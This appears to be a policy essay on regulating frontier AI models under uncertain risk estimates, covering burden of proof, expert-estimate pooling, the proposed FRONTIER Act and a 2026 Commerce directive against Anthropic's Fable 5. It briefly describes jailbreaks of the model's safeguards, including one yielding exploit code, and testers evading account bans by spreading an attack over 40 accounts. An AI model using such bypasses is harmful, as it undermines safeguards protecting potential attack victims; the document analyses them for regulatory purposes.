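American law places the burden of proof differently for different dangers. A company that wants to sell a new drug must show that it is safe and effective, and if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The federal workplace safety agency, by contrast, must show that a risk is significant before it can tighten a limit. It cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, but the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that the old one left workers facing a significant risk. As a rough guide, the lead opinion said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

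The burden of proof alone could decide the case of Model M. Suppose the law allows a risk of up to 2% a year. The experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, so neither the developer nor the regulator can show whether the risk exceeds the limit. The model would therefore stay off the market under the drug rule but go on sale under the benzene rule.

The developer holds most of the evidence and earns the profits, which is a good reason to give it the burden of proof. But nobody can prove that a disaster is rare by waiting to see whether it happens, so a strict burden would amount to a ban. A sensible compromise is to make the developer prove what it can measure, such as how often the safeguards fail, and make the regulator justify its assumptions about everything else, such as how many criminals will try to misuse the model and how much damage they will do.

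The limit itself also needs a basis. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the maximum tolerable yearly risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to somebody else's industrial activity. It regards risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. No government has published comparable figures for a $1 billion cyberattack.

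### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers have long argued about whether scientists can leave such choices to other people. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

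A numerical example illustrates his argument. Suppose that releasing Model M would bring $20 million of benefits in a year, and that the attack would do $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that the yearly risk of the attack is 0.1% if the safeguards work and 10% if they don't. Approving the model when the safeguards don't work costs $80 million on average ($100 million of expected harm minus the benefit). Refusing it when they do work costs $19 million (the benefit minus $1 million of expected harm). Approval is then worthwhile only if the chance that the safeguards don't work is below 19 / (19 + 80), or about 19%, so the regulator needs to be at least 81% confident in them. If the benefit were $60 million, 40% confidence would be enough, even with the same evidence about the safeguards.

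Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that the people who act on those probabilities should make the value judgements. He pointed out that people would want much stronger evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contained no live virus if it were meant for children than if it were meant for animals, so a scientist could not accept the hypothesis for every use. Rudner had expected this reply, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

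Heather Douglas made a more damaging objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She looked at studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined slides of the same rats' livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist has to decide how to count a borderline slide, and one who leans towards "tumour" makes dioxin look more dangerous. Pathologists make these choices before anybody calculates a probability, and the choices make one kind of error more likely than the other.

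The people who mark Model M's test answers face the same problem. Perhaps 10 of the 1,000 answers are clearly useful to an intruder and another 20 are half useful. The failure rate is 1% if the markers count only the clearly useful answers and 3% if they count both kinds, and every later estimate depends on which figure the experts saw.

Regulators should still follow Jeffrey's division of labour, in which experts supply the probabilities and policymakers decide what to do, since nobody elected security experts to decide what the public should tolerate. But Douglas was right that experts' probabilities already depend on choices about which errors matter. The practical remedy is to have markers count the borderline answers separately, then run the calculation with those answers counted each way. If the decision changes, the regulator should choose how to count them and state that choice in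 the decision.

### Applying the FRONTIER Act's definition to Model M

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an acceptable level of risk by weighing it against benefits. A developer's precautions must ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The natural way to apply this is to multiply the size of each benefit and harm by its probability.

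| Pooling rule | Yearly risk | Expected harm | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.7% | $37 million | $20 million | Refuse |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.03% | $10.3 million | $20 million | Approve |

One pooled estimate is above the 2% break-even point and the other is below it. Both rows use the same experts, evidence and legal test, so the choice of formula decides whether Model M goes on sale.

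The plain average is the better choice here because the experts disagree about mechanism and the regulator is calculating an expected loss. A refusal would still depend heavily on the most worried expert, since the expected harm falls to $5.5 million without that expert's view. The regulator would have to explain why that view deserves equal weight.

The bill covers more of the Model M claim than California's SB 53 does, because it counts attacks in which a model helps someone build a cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. But one serious gap in the definition is that it doesn't specify what to compare the model with. A benefit of $20 million would be tiny for a leading model as a whole, but could be realistic as the improvement over a model the developer already sells. An official could reach almost any result by switching between these two comparisons.

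It also sets no cap on risk. A model that brought $1.5 billion of benefits would pass even if a $1 billion attack were certain, and the hospitals that suffered the attack might receive none of the benefits. Congress could fix this by adding a cap that applies regardless of the benefits, as the British limits do. It may have the opportunity, since the bill's sponsors are already revising its treatment of state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the sponsors had not released the full new text by late November.

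### Conditions, stages and expiry dates

The regulator has options besides full release and refusal, such as paying for more information before it decides. If each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, approving Model M now would lose an average of $17 million. A test that revealed which expert was right would let the regulator approve the model in two cases, with net benefits of $19 million and $10 million, and refuse it in the third, for an average gain of about $9.7 million. No real test is that decisive, but even a much less decisive audit could be worth $1 million and a few weeks' delay.

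The regulator can also release the model in stages. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) recommends giving new models to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first. Early access gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before criminals can use the same model to find them. He also wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

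A first stage without incidents is weak evidence about misuse, however, because vetted hospitals and banks don't use a model the way criminals would. It can show how often the safeguards obstruct honest work and whether the developer notices problems. To learn about misuse, the regulator should have skilled attackers try to break the public version's safeguards during the same period. Whether a release can be reversed also depends on its form. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers within hours, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so a regulator should demand much stronger evidence before it lets a developer publish them.

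A conditional approval for Model M might allow access only through the developer's own service, require a fresh safeguard test every month, suspend new accounts if intruders get usable help with more than 1% of requests, and lapse after six months. An expiry date also affects the burden of proof, because the developer has to make its case again when an approval lapses, while the government has to do so when a ban lapses.

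The FRONTIER Act uses expiry dates in the second way. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The Secretary can limit the order to certain users, purposes or channels, or make it apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

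Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary with a weak case could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court.

### The directive against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made a decision on disputed evidence with hardly any of these protections. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

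Commerce gave little explanation. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, officials cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. They did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

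The evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the rival interpretations. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

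In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. Before the launch, it had worked for weeks with the US and British governments and private testers, who had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a way to bypass them broadly. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it had tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

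The two sides disagreed less about what Fable 5 had done than about what it meant. Officials saw a bypass as a sign that the safeguards might fail on worse requests. Anthropic asked what the bypass gave attackers that they didn't already have. Both approaches are reasonable, but Anthropic's has a weakness as a legal test, because every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to competitors' models. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by excluding publicly accessible information from catastrophic risk only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

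The published evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The government could have corrected this by publishing its own assessment, and critics objected most strongly to its failure to do so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis, or make clear why they had singled out one company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

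Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to issue the order. A person who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model, and the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, called the order a significant new use of export controls.

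The government then lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies abroad. Officials can easily overlook this cost of wrongful refusal. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches the wrong people.

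By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear why they justified a worldwide shutdown. Sexton complains that the administration never explained what had made the models safe enough to restore.

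The dispute led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score each technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easy it is to find. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have argued about a score in June. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. Meanwhile, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

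No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Legion would have faced a further obstacle, because the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary and recommended repealing it.

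The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another Fable 5 directive, because officials could say they were acting on some other national security ground.

### What American judges ask of a regulator

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can cancel a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the FRONTIER Act applies the same test to final emergency orders. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the rule because it doubted that automatic belts would help much. It never explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data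 and explain how its decision follows from the facts. Judges also consider only the reasons an agency gave when it decided, so its lawyers cannot defend a badly explained refusal of Model M with new reasons in court.

Judges do not require an agency to be certain. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. Environmental groups had objected that nobody knew whether this was true. The Court accepted the assumption because the commission had openly considered the uncertainty and had deliberately overstated the releases in other figures in the same assessment. The justices wrote that courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

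The yearly risk from Model M is that kind of prediction. A judge would not decide whether 3.7% or 1.03% was the better estimate. But the developer would certainly argue that the regulator chose the formula that produced a refusal, and the regulator could lose if it had ignored this objection. The regulator would be much safer if it had published its pooling rule, with reasons, before it appointed the experts.

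Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means. For 40 years they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still give an agency discretion within limits. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a judge would decide whether "anticipated benefits" meant all of a model's benefits or only the improvement over existing models, and for Model M that decision could matter more than any expert's estimate.

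In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far an environmental study should go. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of eastern Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court faulted the board for not examining the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The statute in the case requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to prevent them, so the decision may help an AI regulator only by analogy. The regulator could still cite it to defend studying attacks that use Model M but not the products that other companies might build on it.

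A regulator must also be fair to developers who relied on its earlier advice. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids had to show that selling their products was appropriate for the protection of public health. They complained that the Food and Drug Administration had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously found that the agency's refusals were consistent enough with its earlier guidance on scientific evidence. But the agency had also told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from children were critical, then refused the applications without reading the plans. The Court told the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered.

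An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers how people relied on the old one. If the regulator had told Model M's developer that a test with 1,000 requests would be enough, it could still ask for 10,000 after a new kind of attack appeared, but it would have to acknowledge that it had changed the requirement.

### Departing from expert advice in the European Union

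European judges have a more specific rule for regulators who reject their own experts' advice. In 1998 the EU's Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99, 2002) and lost.

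The court held that the EU's institutions may act before scientists fully understand a danger, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk. They may also reject a scientific committee's opinion, provided they give reasons at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The judges added that scientists' expertise does not entitle them to exercise public authority. The ruling fits Jeffrey's view of the division of labour, but adds that officials who dispute the science must give scientific reasons.

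If the European Commission's scientific panel concluded that Model M was safe enough to sell, the Commission could still restrict the model, but it would have to give more than a preference for caution as its reason. It could rely on other qualified experts and explain which of the panel's assumptions it rejected. Or it could accept the panel's estimate of the risk and explain why the public should not have to bear it. The second option is more honest when the disagreement is really about values.

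### What the written decision must record

A regulator that expects a challenge should write its decision so that a judge, the developer and a critical expert can each follow it. For Model M, it should record:

1. The exact claim, the version of the model, and the safeguards the decision assumes.
2. Who had the burden of proof, how strong the proof had to be, and which law says so.
3. The highest acceptable risk, who set it, and whether they did so before seeing the results.
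4. The evidence the regulator relied on, and anything the auditor asked for but did not see.
5. Every expert's estimate, the pooling rule and the date the regulator chose it, and the result under the main alternative.
6. How markers treated borderline answers, and whether a different treatment would change the decision.
7. The benefits and harms it counted, who receives them, and what it compared the model with.
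8. The estimated cost of wrongly approving the model and of wrongly refusing it.
9. The conditions and stages it considered, with reasons for rejecting any that might have worked.
10. Any change from its earlier guidance, and how it treated developers who had relied on that guidance.
11. The date the decision expires, and the events that would reopen it sooner.
12. Each dissenting expert's view, in words the expert has approved, with a reply at the same technical level.

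The last entry will often take the most work. For a refusal of Model M, part of it might read:

> One expert put the yearly risk at 0.1% because the developer closes accounts after repeated refusals. We accept that closing accounts stops most casual users. We gave the estimate equal weight but did not rely on it alone, because outside testers kept an attack going for nine days by spreading it across 40 accounts. If the developer can detect such groups of accounts, we will reconsider this decision.
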